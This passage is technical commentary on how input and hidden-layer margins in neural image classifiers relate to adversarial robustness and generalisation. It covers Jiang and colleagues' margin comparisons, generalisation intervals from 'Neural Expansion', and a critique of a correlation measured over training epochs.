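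Measurements of input margins also suggest that robustness and generalisation depend on different directions. Jiang and colleagues compared networks that had all fitted their training data almost perfectly. One, trained with 20% corrupted labels, had a test accuracy of 55.2%, and another had 85.1%. The more accurate network had larger hidden-layer margins but slightly smaller input margins, so by this estimate it was slightly less robust to input changes.

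*Neural Expansion* (2026) defines a generalisation interval for each direction as the distance an input can move that way before the prediction changes. The robust radius is the shortest of these intervals. In the two-feature example, the accurate classifier's interval is 0.1 towards the nearest error and unlimited along the first feature.

In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the average interval rose from around 7 after one epoch to 11.5 after 50. The intervals grew in directions where the last hidden layer responds weakly to input changes, but shrank in the most sensitive directions. A network can therefore become stable in most directions while its robust radius falls. In a CIFAR-10 network, only about 10 to 15 of the 3,072 input directions had a noticeable effect on that layer, so the average interval can grow a lot without any gain in robustness.

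*Neural Expansion* also reports a correlation of 0.99 between the growth of the intervals and test accuracy in three runs, but this correlation is across ten epochs of training the same kind of network. Almost anything that rises steadily during training, including the number of training steps, correlates strongly with test accuracy over those epochs. Comparing separately trained networks with the same training loss would be a more informative test.

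The success of the constrained margin supports the same conclusion. An attacker can change an image in any direction, including ones in which real images hardly vary, but new examples from the same source differ from the training examples mostly in the directions of natural variation. A margin restricted to those directions can therefore be large even if the robust radius is tiny. The all-layer margin allows changes in every direction at every layer, so it could predict generalisation poorly for the same reason as the robust radius.

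AMO complicates the comparison between robustness and accuracy because it perturbs the hidden layers and lowers clean error. But its one-step perturbations are very small, so it is closer to the mild attacks in the example than to standard adversarial training. Wei and Ma report only the error under attack for robust AMO, so it is unknown whether adding hidden perturbations to adversarial training recovers any of the lost clean accuracy.
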